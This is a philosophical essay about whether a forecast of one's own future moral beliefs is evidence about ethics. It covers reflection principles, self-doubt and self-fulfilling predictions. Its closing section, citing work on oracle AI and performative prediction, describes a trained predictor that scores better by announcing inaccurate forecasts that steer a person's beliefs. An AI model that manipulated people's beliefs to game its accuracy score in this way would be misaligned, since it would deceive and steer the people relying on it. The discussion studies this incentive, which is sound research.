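Sometimes the ideal conditions change what Ana is asking about. For example, she might ask whether she has a reason to read more about farming. If her reasons depend on what a fully informed Ana would want to do, she has no reason to read more, because a fully informed Ana would already know it all and be bored. Robert Shope called this mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. People commit it when they explain an actual fact by what would happen in other circumstances and overlook that those circumstances would change the fact.

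Railton's adviser avoids the mistake, because we ask what the informed Ana would want the *uninformed* Ana to do. She would presumably tell her to read. Smith makes the same point with an example from Gary Watson, in which a man has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm, and would walk over and shake hands. But if the real man walks over, he will probably hit his opponent. A fully rational version of him, advising him as he is, would tell him to leave the court.

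In the example from the beginning, Ana's ideal self believes that eating animals is wrong only when they have suffered. Her ideal self can act on that belief because she knows where every chop came from, but Ana can't tell from a picture of a barn on the label whether the pig suffered. So if Ana asks the machine what her ideal self would eat, the answer may be pork, but it may well be beans if she asks what her ideal self would want her to eat, given what she can find out in a shop.

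Appealing to an adviser, though, weakens part of the appeal of these theories, which was that a person's good, or her reasons, could move her. The further the adviser goes beyond her, the more listening to him resembles taking a stranger's word. She may be unmoved by the wishes of someone who has read everything, feels nothing she feels and can't explain himself in terms she would understand.

### Two reading lists

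All of this assumes that reflection would lead Ana to a single view. Suppose she reads two books, both accurate and well argued. The first is by a philosopher who asks why we may painlessly kill a grown pig for food but not a human infant, when the pig has at least as much going on in its mind. The philosopher concludes that every pig is somebody, whose life isn't ours to take. The second is by a farmer whose pigs live outdoors and die without fear. He argues that death harms a creature by cutting off its plans, that pigs have no plans, and that his pigs would never have lived if nobody ate pork.

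If Ana starts with the philosopher, she gets used to thinking of each pig as somebody. She then reads the farmer and believes everything he says about how his animals live. But his remark that the pigs owe him their existence sounds to her like a father claiming the right to kill his son, and she decides it is wrong to eat even these pigs. If she starts with the farmer, she gets used to the idea that what a creature loses by dying depends on what it had to look forward to. She then reads the philosopher and agrees that infants have no plans either, but decides that killing them is still wrong because of the future they will grow into and the people who love them. She concludes that she may eat the farmer's pigs.

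Both Anas have read the same two books and accept the same non-moral facts. Neither contradicts herself, and each can explain where the other went wrong. They disagree because they read the books in a different order, and the first book shaped what seemed obvious to each of them and how she interpreted the second. So even a machine that never errs can't give Ana a single answer about what she would believe after reading both.

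She could try rereading the books in the opposite order, but she would already be convinced by then. Alternating chapters would only add a third order. She might let her ideal self choose the order, but there are two ideal selves, and each would recommend the order that produced it. Carlsmith, who used to treat idealising subjectivism as his best guess, makes this point with a harsher example, in which somebody brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips could also come to see the brainwashing as enlightenment. For reasons like these, he doubts that the view can supply the authoritative standard people hope to get from it.

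Counting how often Ana reaches each view won't obviously help either. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, and a good enough machine could predict that Ana would end up against eating pigs in 60 per cent of them. A realist might treat that as weak evidence that eating pigs is wrong. An idealising subjectivist can't, because he thinks there is no fact about what is right for Ana apart from what she would believe after ideal reflection. He could add a rule that the majority of orders decides, but he would need a reason to prefer it to other rules, such as one requiring all the orders to agree.

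The theories treat such a split differently. For Firth, eating the farmer's pigs is wrong only if any ideal observer would disapprove of it, so if both Anas could meet his conditions and still disagree, the claim that it is wrong would be false. Smith would have to say that at least one of them has not finished reasoning, or give up the claim that there is a reason here that holds for everybody. Street would ask what Ana's judgements committed her to before she had read either book. They might not have committed her to anything definite, since she hadn't yet asked herself what makes death bad.

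Real people may differ in this way too. Richard Brandt, a philosopher who studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, reported that Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, which often died as a result, and that adults saw little wrong in this. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why their reaction differed from his, such as that birds feel no pain, but couldn't find one. He concluded that the disagreement might survive full information. Critics have answered that an outsider can easily miss what a practice means to its participants, so his evidence is suggestive at best.

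An idealising subjectivist can reasonably accept some of this. Many useful words have no exact boundary. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a man must have to count as bald. The two Anas disagree about the farmer's pigs, but both condemn the shed where animals suffer all their lives, and neither thinks it is fine to torture a cat. If Ana would reach those shared judgements whatever order she read in, an idealised forecast would settle those questions for her, assuming that one of these theories is true, but it would not settle the question about pigs that live well and die without fear.

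It is harder to say whether that leaves Ana anything to find out about those pigs. A realist will say that one of her two ideal selves is mistaken, and that she should look for the mistake. She can't do that if there is no independent fact for either of them to be mistaken about. Carlsmith, who sees ethics as a way of deciding what to do, adds that no argument can force a person to become something she doesn't want to be. Ana would then have to choose which ideal self to listen to, and the machine could only predict how each of them would feel about the choice.

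## When is a forecast of one's own belief evidence about ethics?

Ana can learn something about ethics from the machine without thinking that her own attitudes make anything right or wrong. The machine forecast that in ten years she will believe that eating animals is wrong. That is a fact about her, and facts about people can be evidence about ethics when the people are good judges of it. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski imagines a wise and good friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whichever cause she thinks worthiest. Someone convinced that the worthiest cause is relieving poverty would expect to find her at the homeless shelter, while someone convinced that it is the workers' revolution would look for her among the local communists. Podgorski's point is that what we expect a good judge to do depends on which moral claims we accept.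 Conversely, anyone who sees Ulrikke at the shelter has a little evidence that relieving poverty is the worthiest cause, because she would be less likely to be there if it weren't.

So Ana needs to know how much her older self is like Ulrikke.

### Trusting a later self

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person trusts her later self completely. His reflection principle is:

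P_now(A given that P_later(A) = r) = r

Here A is any claim, P_now(A) is a person's present credence in it, and P_later(A) is her credence at some later time. Her credence in A, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in it, should be r. So if Ana knew that in ten years she would be 90 per cent confident that eating animals is wrong, she should be 90 per cent confident today. If she didn't know what her later credence would be, her present credence should be the average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thought she was equally likely to end up 90 per cent or 10 per cent confident, with no other possibilities, she should be 50 per cent confident today.

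*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) uses a weather forecaster to show that the principle has some everyday appeal. At six in the evening, the forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. But his own manual implies that his eight o'clock update will put the chance below 20 per cent, whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is flawed because he could already have worked out that it was too high.

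In 1984 van Fraassen had relied on a different argument, about betting. Suppose Ana has the ticket that pays £10 if eating animals is wrong. Her credence that it is wrong is 0.4, and she knows it will be 0.9 in ten years, but she doesn't raise it now. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from her today for £4 and sell it back to her in ten years for £9. Each trade seems fair to her when she makes it, but she loses £5 whether or not eating animals is wrong.

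The trick also works if Ana is unsure what she will think. Suppose she gives herself a 50 per cent chance of reaching 0.9, and assuming that she will reach it leaves her current credence at 0.4. The bookmaker buys the ticket from her for £4, and they agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 0.9. He also bets her £2.50 at even odds that she won't reach it. If she does, he sells the ticket back to her for £9, so she loses £5 on the ticket and wins £2.50 on the side bet. If she doesn't, they cancel the sale and she loses £2.50 on the side bet. Either way she is £2.50 poorer. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and van Fraassen took vulnerability like Ana's to be a sign of incoherent credences.

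### A drug, a plate of spaghetti and the Sirens

Critics soon found cases in which following the principle would be absurd. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take LSQ tonight can predict that she will have this confidence tomorrow. By the reflection principle, she should already be 99 per cent confident that she will be able to fly, although taking the drug is no evidence of that.

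William Talbott's example from the same year involves forgetting. A man eating spaghetti for dinner knows that he will eventually forget tonight's menu and remember only that he used to have spaghetti about one night in ten. His credence that he had it tonight will then be 0.1, but he would be foolish to lower it to 0.1 while he is still eating.

The oldest example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. On the usual reading, he expects to believe during the song that the rocks lead to peace and happiness, but he doesn't adopt that belief in advance. His case is the closest to Ana's because the song changes his values as well as his beliefs, and while listening he would presumably say that he had finally understood something.

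Van Fraassen stopped relying on the betting argument but kept the principle. By 1995 he had two replies to cases like these. First, some of the states that people foresee are not opinions, so the principle doesn't apply to them. A person who talks in her sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates, for example, isn't saying what she thinks. Second, when the later state is an opinion, he appeals to the person's integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, and to discount any new sympathy for materialism that she notices in herself, rather than simply predict her conversion. He compares her to people whose chilblains ache before rain, who learn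 to wait for a stronger ache before expecting rain if the condition gets worse.

This is good advice for the scientist, but it doesn't help Ana much. The machine never errs, so she already knows what she will believe. She can resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, but she can't learn from the forecast whether she will keep to that. Van Fraassen concedes that there is a continuum between losing one's mind and thinking well, with fatigue, alcohol and infatuation somewhere in the middle. If Ana came round to her partner's view when tired, after years of arguing, she would be in the middle too. Everybody who might consult the machine falls short of the ideal, and according to *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013), there is a general consensus that the principle, taken as a rule about how much authority to give one's future self, doesn't apply to such people.

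### Making allowances

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) explains what was wrong with the betting argument. A person who is certain of both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, and bets can expose the error. But someone who expects to think badly later may be right about that. She can also be led into losing bets, but only because she will make foolish trades while drugged. Her forecast gives her a good reason to avoid betting tomorrow, but no reason to believe she can fly. Briggs calls her condition self-doubt and sees nothing necessarily wrong with it.

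The principle does hold, Briggs argues, for someone who is certain that everything she will learn is true and that she will respond to it rationally. Hardly anyone can be certain of this, so Briggs adds a version for everybody else:

P_now(A given that P_later(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence would support. With LSQ, D is the whole difference between 0.99 and her present credence, so foreseeing her later belief gives her no reason to change that credence. Briggs also discusses Patrick Maher's example of Persi, a magician so eloquent that he can convince you of anything he says about a fair coin toss. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows how the coin landed. If he doesn't, he is guessing. Suppose you learn that you are going to be certain it landed heads. There is a 90 per cent chance that he knew and a 5 per cent chance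 that he guessed correctly, so your credence in heads should be 0.95, and D is 0.05. A future belief can therefore tell you a lot even when you expect to hold it too strongly.

The original principle can still hold when people are fallible. Briggs uses the example of Rational Joe, borrowed from Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, but he doesn't expect to do one more than the other, so his expected future credence is still the right one for him to have now. Ana has more reason to worry about influences that push her in one direction, such as a partner who argues only for vegetarianism.

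Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates two things that people trust when they defer to someone. One is her information and the other is her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk weather forecaster may have excellent data and draw silly conclusions from them. A sober one may reason perfectly without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgement but know something she doesn't, you should believe what she would believe if she knew it too. Elga writes this as

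P(H given that the adviser has credences P′) = P′(H given X)

where H is the claim in question and X is your extra information. This handles the spaghetti, because the forgetful later self would be confident about tonight's dinner if somebody reminded him of the plate. It could matter to Ana as well. If in ten years she has forgotten the farmer's argument that a pig has no plans for death to cut short, she should ask what her older self would believe with that argument fresh in her mind.

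Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to trust anyone's judgement completely. If a good weather forecaster became confident that it would rain aubergines, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Usually people should defer in part, so they have to decide how good an adviser's judgement is. Elga offers no substantive answer to that question, which he compares in scope to asking when evidence supports a hypothesis. Briggs's formula doesn't answer it either. It follows from the rules of probability and specifies how to use D, but Ana has to supply D herself.

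### Ana's numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on what Ana supplies. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that eating animals is wrong. Whether or not it is wrong, there is a 0.7 chance that she will believe the truth about it in ten years. The machine is fallible in this example. It predicts her later belief correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors don't depend on whether eating animals is wrong. The example ignores any effect that hearing the forecast has on her.

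The machine predicts that she will believe eating animals is wrong. If it is wrong, the probability that she will believe so and the machine predicts this correctly is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665. The probability that she won't believe so and the machine mistakenly predicts that she will is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. The total probability of the prediction is therefore 0.68. If eating animals isn't wrong, the probability of the same prediction is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.32. She started with an even chance of each, so her new credence that eating animals is wrong should be 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.32), which is 0.68.

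With a perfect machine, her new credence would be 0.70. If her later belief were as likely to be false as true, her credence would stay at 0.5 however accurate the machine was. The table gives her new credence for other combinations of the machine's accuracy and the reliability of her later belief.

| Chance that her later belief is true | Machine 75% accurate | Machine 95% accurate | Perfect machine |
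|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A more accurate machine can't make up for Ana's own unreliability about ethics. If her later belief has a 0.7 chance of being true, improving the machine from 95 per cent accuracy to perfection adds only 0.02 to her credence in that belief. Raising the chance from 0.7 to 0.9, with the machine still at 95 per cent, adds 0.18. If her later belief is more likely to be false than true, perhaps because somebody with something to sell will mislead her, the forecast should lower her credence, and a more accurate machine should lower it further.

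If "believe" here means having a credence of 0.9, Ana's credence should rise to 0.9 under van Fraassen's original principle, but with a perfect machine it should rise only to 0.70. The difference, Briggs's D, is 0.2. With the 95 per cent machine, she should move from her initial credence of 0.4 to 0.59, so she should be willing to pay a little under £6 for the ticket.

It matters that the 0.7 applies whether or not eating animals is wrong. Suppose instead that Ana is about to move in with vegetarians who have a 90% chance of converting her, whatever the truth about animals is. A forecast that she will come to believe eating animals is wrong would then be no evidence that it is, because she would be just as likely to get that forecast if it were not wrong. This holds even though she will very probably end up with a true belief if eating animals is wrong. The forecast is evidence only if her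 older self is more likely to hold the belief if it is true than if it is false.

(Whether a person ought to hold a moral belief on evidence of this kind is a further question. The arithmetic only shows how strong the evidence would be.)

### Learning and drift

Whether Ana should give her older self a 0.7 depends on what happens to her in the next ten years. Briggs gives an example of someone who can foresee a change in her outlook but not whether it will be an improvement. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at the imaginary William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and expects to come out with a credence of 0.9 that God exists. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards, she might ignore the prediction. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a more sentimental kind of evidence that she has been missing, she should move to 0.9 before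 she enrols. If she expects a mixture, perhaps because the evidence is real but the professors overstate it, she might move part of the way.

A machine that predicted her belief would give her the same forecast in all three cases.

Some of the things that could change Ana's mind would clearly count as learning. She might visit a farm and see how the pigs live, or notice that she would never treat a dog that way and find no difference that justifies treating pigs worse. Other causes look more like drift. She might lose her taste for rich food as she gets older, pick up her friends' opinions because she is tired of being the only one who disagrees, or get a job offer from a company that sells plant-based sausages.

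If Ana expects evidence that would change her mind, she may have reason to change it before the evidence arrives. Briggs discusses Luc Bovens's example of a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery. The scientist knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence now, even though she only expects the evidence and doesn't yet have it, if she is certain that it will be true and not misleading and that she will respond to it properly. By the same reasoning, if Ana were certain that in ten years she would have found a good argument against eating animals and weighed it properly, she could act on that before knowing how the argument goes.

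Spohn (2023) keeps the reflection principle for learning and other favourable changes of mind, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. To use these principles, a person has to know which kind of change she is facing. That is easy if she will forget having eaten spaghetti, but often hard if her moral opinions will change, even when she knows exactly what will cause the change.

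Ana might develop an allergy to red meat and then come to believe that eating meat is wrong. Although this change looks like pure drift, because an allergy teaches her nothing about animals, the allergy may have removed a bias. Perhaps her love of bacon had been stopping her from taking the arguments seriously, and she considered them fairly only once she couldn't eat it. Or the allergy may have given her a new bias, since people like to find a moral principle in something they have to do anyway. From a complete history of the next ten years, she could learn that the allergy caused the change, but she would still have to work out which of these had happened.

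### Reliable about what?

Realists and subjectivists mean different things when they call Ana's older self reliable. For a realist, she is reliable if her beliefs tend to match moral facts that don't depend on her. The realist then has to explain what connects her beliefs to those facts, as air pressure connects a barometer to the weather. If wrongness is a natural property related to suffering, the connection might be her growing knowledge of how animals suffer. If moral facts are more like mathematical facts, it might be careful reasoning. Without a connection, any match would be luck, and the forecast would leave her credence at 0.5.

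For an idealising subjectivist, a 0.7 means there is a 70 per cent chance that Ana in ten years will agree with her ideal self. This is easier to investigate, because he can ask whether she will still be missing important facts or will have formed her opinion when she was too tired to think. An actual forecast is then indirect evidence of what an idealised forecast would be.

Even so, her older self might be a poor guide. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* defends the view that only a person's current desires are fundamental sources of reasons, and builds on the observation that people often fail to recognise their own true current concerns. On such a view, Ana at forty-five might be a good guide for Ana today if she has learned what she cared about all along, but not if she has come to care about other things. If different reading orders would lead to different ideal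 selves, as with the farmer's pigs, there may be no single answer for her older self to get right.

### Checking the judge

Ana can't check her moral beliefs against the moral facts, so the nearest thing she has to a track record is her own past. Over the last ten years she has changed her mind about several moral questions, and nearly all the changes seem to her like improvements. She might conclude that she tends to get better at ethics and will continue to.

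But she is using the opinions she ended up with to judge how she reached them. Elga discusses the same mistake, which philosophers call bootstrapping, for colour vision. Someone looks at a wall that seems red, concludes that it is red, and notes that her eyes were right this time. After a hundred walls she has a perfect record, but she has checked her colour vision only against itself. Ana's review of her own past would be no better. The law student who goes to work for a tobacco company could review his past in the same way after ten years and conclude that he had grown wiser.

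She could ask instead how sensible her older self will be about other moral questions. Elga considers two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. If they were multiplying large numbers, Ann could judge Beth's ability from her training and past results without working out the answer herself. Ann has no such neutral way to judge Beth's views on abortion, because they also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth is mistaken about most of this, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either.

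Elga uses the example to explain why Ann need not give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own. Ana could apply the same reasoning to her older self. If she learned that she would come to think it fine to torture cats, she would be right to disregard her older self's ethical views. But if she trusts her older self only as far as they already agree, every disagreement will lower her trust, including any in which her older self has corrected a mistake.

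Some signs of good judgement are easier to check, such as whether Ana will know more about pigs, contradict herself less often and have less to gain from the answer. An idealising subjectivist can use these signs directly if they are part of what he means by ideal reflection. A realist has to assume that they lead people towards moral truth, but he could test this assumption on questions he regards as settled, for instance by checking whether people who learned more about slavery, and had nothing to gain from it, were more likely to condemn it. This test assumes that slavery is wrong but nothing about eating animals, so it isn't circular in the way that Ana's review of her own past was. Its weakness is that a method that does well on easy questions may do badly on hard ones.

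Philosophers split almost evenly over eating animals in the 2020 survey, which is a reason to doubt a figure as high as 0.7. If each member of a large group had that chance of being right, and they formed their views independently, about 70 per cent would give the same answer. But philosophers don't form their views independently, and most of them probably grew up eating meat, so a shared bias could make them look less reliable than they are. Many respondents may also have thought about the question no harder than Ana has.

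A figure of 0.7 therefore looks generous, though Ana needn't fall back to 0.5 just because she can't prove that she will do better. If she thinks 0.7 and 0.5 are equally likely to be the right figure for her older self, she should use their average, 0.6. Starting from an even chance, the forecast from the 95 per cent machine would then raise her credence that eating animals is wrong to 0.59.

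## What happens to the forecast once the person hears it?

The machine tells Ana what she will believe while she is still making up her mind, and hearing the forecast may change what she comes to believe. The arithmetic that took her from an even chance to 0.68 leaves out this effect, because it treats her older self like a barometer, which gives the same reading whether or not anyone looks at it.

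Predictions about people often affect whether they come true. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people believe it. If enough customers hear that their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings and it fails. Other predictions turn out false because people hear them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention forecasts of heavy traffic, which may lead drivers to take other roads. A prediction can also change behavior without being announced. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can guess what the agent expects of him and may take more care.

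Ana might like the idea of becoming someone who cares about animals, and come to care about them. Or she might be so annoyed at being told what she will believe that she rejects the belief. A forecaster has to allow for her reaction to the forecast, then for her reaction to the corrected forecast, and so on, apparently without end.

### A line across a square

Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecaster can often escape this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the market for an ordinary commodity, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. If a forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive, for instance, farmers may plant more of it and bring the price down. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the market model as

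p = R(P)

where P is the price that the forecaster announces, p is the price that results, and R describes how the market reacts. The forecaster needs a price P* for which R(P*) = P*, so that announcing it brings about exactly that price. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. There is always at least one if prices stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that a small change in the announcement never makes the result jump.

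A graph shows why. The announced figure runs along the bottom of a square, from 0 to 100, and the resulting figure runs up the side on the same scale. A line across the square, from the left edge to the right, shows the result of each possible announcement. The result matches the announcement wherever this line meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line can't start below the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom, and it can't finish above it, because the diagonal finishes at the top. If the line has no breaks, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

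An election with invented figures shows the same thing. Without a poll, 52 per cent of voters would choose a candidate. For every point above 50 that a poll gives her, she loses half a point, because some of her supporters decide she is safe and vote for the underdog. If the pollster publishes 52, she loses one point and gets 51, so the poll is wrong. If he publishes 51⅓, she loses two-thirds of a point and gets 51⅓, as the poll predicted.

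The pollster could work that out only because he knew how people would have voted without a poll and how they would react to one. Palacio-Vera points out that the right announcement also depends on how far the public will believe it, so an accurate forecast might exist without any forecaster ever finding it. There might also be no accurate forecast to find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

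Ana's machine never errs about her, so it has the knowledge that real pollsters lack, but it still needs her reaction to have no jumps. Scriven thought that real elections might well have a jump at 50 per cent, because that is where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate has 52 per cent support but loses five points if a poll puts her ahead. Any poll above 50 then leaves her with 47, and any other poll leaves her with 52. On the graph, the line jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no poll can be right. If she lost only one point, she would still win with 51, and a poll of 51 would be right.

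The argument also applies better to Ana than to an electorate, because her credence can change by any amount, while an election result can only change by whole votes.

### How much weight Ana gives the forecast

A small model shows what the argument implies for her. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. The machine announces a credence, x. Left to herself, Ana would reason her way to a credence of c that eating animals is wrong. She gives the announcement a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and ends up at

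(1 − w)c + wx

Suppose c is 0.3 and w is 0.6, so she gives the machine's forecast somewhat more weight than her own view. If it announces 0.7, she ends up at 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7, which is 0.54. The forecast has moved her a long way, but it is false. If the machine announced 0.54 instead, she would end up at 0.444, and if it announced 0.444, she would end up at about 0.386. Each correction removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.3. If the machine announces 0.3, she ends up at 0.3.

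No other announcement would be accurate. A forecast x is accurate when x = (1 − w)c + wx, which rearranges to (1 − w)(x − c) = 0, so x must equal c unless w is 1. On the graph, Ana's reaction is a straight line with slope w, which is flatter than the diagonal and so crosses the diagonal only once.

As long as Ana gives any weight to her own reasoning, then, a machine that has to be right can only tell her what she would have concluded without it, though she may not know that conclusion yet because she hasn't done the reasoning. A machine that doesn't have to be right has more influence. Palacio-Vera notes that in some circumstances a forecaster who knew exactly how far people believed him could publish a false prediction while privately making a correct one. A machine could do the same by announcing 0.7 to Ana after calculating that this would bring her to 0.54.

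In the model, the announcement affects her only by pulling her towards the number she hears. But hearing any forecast might prompt her to read about farming, as it did in the original story. If the reading would raise c from 0.3 to 0.5, the only accurate announcement is 0.5, which is not what she would have believed without hearing a forecast.

If w is 1, Ana ends up at x, whatever x is, so her line on the graph is the diagonal. The machine would be right whether it announced 0.9 or 0.1, so its being right gives her no evidence about eating animals, or even about what she would have thought on her own.

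A person can reach a weight of 1 without being gullible. If Ana trusts the machine completely and follows van Fraassen's reflection principle, she will adopt the announced credence at once, and unless something changes it, she will still have it in ten years. But an older self who believes whatever the machine announced is not a reliable judge of ethics, so the forecast could be evidence about the ethics of eating animals only if something about those ethics had influenced the number the machine announced.

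### The contrary brother

Ana's brother can't bear being told what he thinks, and always ends up believing the opposite of any yes-or-no forecast he hears. If he hears a forecast that he will think it wrong to eat animals, he will think there is nothing wrong with it, and vice versa. The machine therefore can't tell him either forecast without making it false.

The machine fails here more because the brother's answer jumps between yes and no than because he is contrary. If the machine could announce a credence of x, and he responded by settling on 1 − x, then announcing 0.5 would be accurate. With only yes and no available, a machine that never errs would have to say nothing to him, although it could still make a prediction and tell somebody else.

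In the 1960s philosophers argued about whether cases like this reveal something about human freedom. Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, was willing to suppose that the brain is as regular as clockwork. He also assumed that a person's brain changes when she comes to believe something new. A scientist who has examined Ana's brain predicts which dish she will choose. If she believed the prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist examined, so the prediction might not hold. The scientist could make another prediction that allowed for her believing it, but that one would be sure to hold only if she did believe it. She therefore need not be mistaken if she rejected it.

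Neither prediction requires her "unconditional assent", MacKay's (1970) term in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* for assent that people are logically committed to, whether they like it or not, once they accept the theory and data behind a claim. For example, anyone who accepts the theory and data of astronomy must accept the predicted date of the next eclipse, which will happen whatever they think. MacKay concluded that a free choice is logically indeterminate for the person making it, even if onlookers could predict it correctly.

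MacKay's argument applies to only some of the forecasts that Ana might hear. In the model with c at 0.3, if the machine announces 0.3, she ends up at 0.3 whether she gives the forecast a weight of 0.6 or ignores it. The forecast is accurate either way, so she would be mistaken to reject it. The argument does apply when the machine announces 0.9 and Ana might believe it completely or not at all. She ends up at 0.9 if she believes it and at 0.3 if she ignores it, so she would be right either way, and she can't tell from the forecast which to do.

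That limits what the machine can usefully tell Ana, but it doesn't obviously mean there is no fact about what she will believe. An onlooker could write down what she was going to believe and seal it in an envelope. When she opened it ten years later, she would have to agree that it had been true all along.

Scriven argued that sometimes nobody can make the prediction even in secret. He considered a person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows about him, and has time to do the same calculations before he chooses. Suppose this person is Ana's brother, choosing between pork and beans. If the predictor's information implied that he would order pork, he would work that out and order beans. So true information about him can't imply that he will order pork, and by the same reasoning it can't imply that he will order beans. In Scriven's words, "Secret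 predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He noted that the argument isn't specific to humans, since anyone could program a computer to be just as contrary.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the person being predicted can both have enough computing power at the same time. The predictor needs enough to finish its calculation, since otherwise its failure wouldn't be evidence about prediction in general. The person needs enough to repeat that calculation, so that he can learn the prediction and defy it. But the predictor has to work out what the person will do, including his attempt to work out the prediction, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other has. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could have enough at once. If the predictor finishes and the person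 doesn't, he can't learn the prediction in order to defy it. If the predictor can't finish, it can only guess, and a more powerful one might have succeeded. They allow that for any predictor there may be some person it can't predict, but it doesn't follow that there is some person whom no predictor could predict.

This reply applies only to predictions that the brother has to work out for himself. Lewis and Richardson grant that if he is told the prediction, he will do something else. The reply therefore doesn't cover a machine that tells people their future beliefs, because its predictions aren't secret.

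More recently, Takács has argued that the paradox rules out any omniscient predictor, and that determinism, the view that earlier events fix all later ones, therefore contradicts itself. That seems too strong, because someone who watched the machine and the brother without telling either of them anything could predict both the announcement and the defiance without contradiction.

A prediction about what someone will eat for dinner is also easier to defy than one about what they will believe. The person in Scriven's argument chooses between actions, and most people can't choose their beliefs in that way. The brother can order beans out of spite, but he can't so easily decide out of spite that pigs matter. He could claim to believe the opposite of every forecast, but it would be odder if he really came to believe it.

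### What a score for accuracy rewards

People like Ana, who drift towards what they hear, cause a different problem from people like her brother. There may be several accurate forecasts for someone like Ana, and something has to determine which one the machine announces. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, discuss this problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. A widely trusted oracle could correctly predict either a rise or a fall in share prices, because people would buy or sell in response and move prices in the predicted direction.

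Developers commonly train a predictor by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. The simplest score for Ana would be the distance between the credence the machine announces and the credence she ends up with. Every fixed point would then get a perfect score. If Ana's weight is 1, announcing 0.9 scores as well as announcing 0.1, so an accident of how the developers set up the machine would determine what she came to believe.

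The machine might instead give a yes-or-no forecast and score a point each time it is right. Suppose that if it told Ana she would come to think eating animals is wrong, it would be right 80 per cent of the time, because she would have to change her habits and might give up. If it told her she would see nothing wrong with eating them, it would be right 95 per cent of the time, because that takes no effort. Training would push the machine towards the second forecast because that belief is easier to bring about, whether or not eating animals is wrong.

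Forecasters who give probabilities are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic score. This counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the announced probability. If the announcement doesn't affect the event, the forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is generally not true when the announcement does affect the event.

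Ana's figures can illustrate this if they now stand for the probability that she will believe, in ten years, that eating animals is wrong. Without a forecast, she has a 0.3 chance of believing it, and the announcement has a weight of 0.6. If the machine announces 0.3, the forecast is accurate and the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it announces 0, her chance of believing it falls to 0.12, and the expected penalty also falls to 0.12. The machine scores better with this inaccurate forecast because it makes Ana much more predictable. Giving the machine less influence reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.2, the machine scores best by announcing about 0.23, which brings the true chance to about 0.29.

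Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, so Ana's case is not unusual. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scores that keep the error as small as desired, but these scores must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They also prove that no proper score can keep the error arbitrarily small for questions with more than two possible answers.

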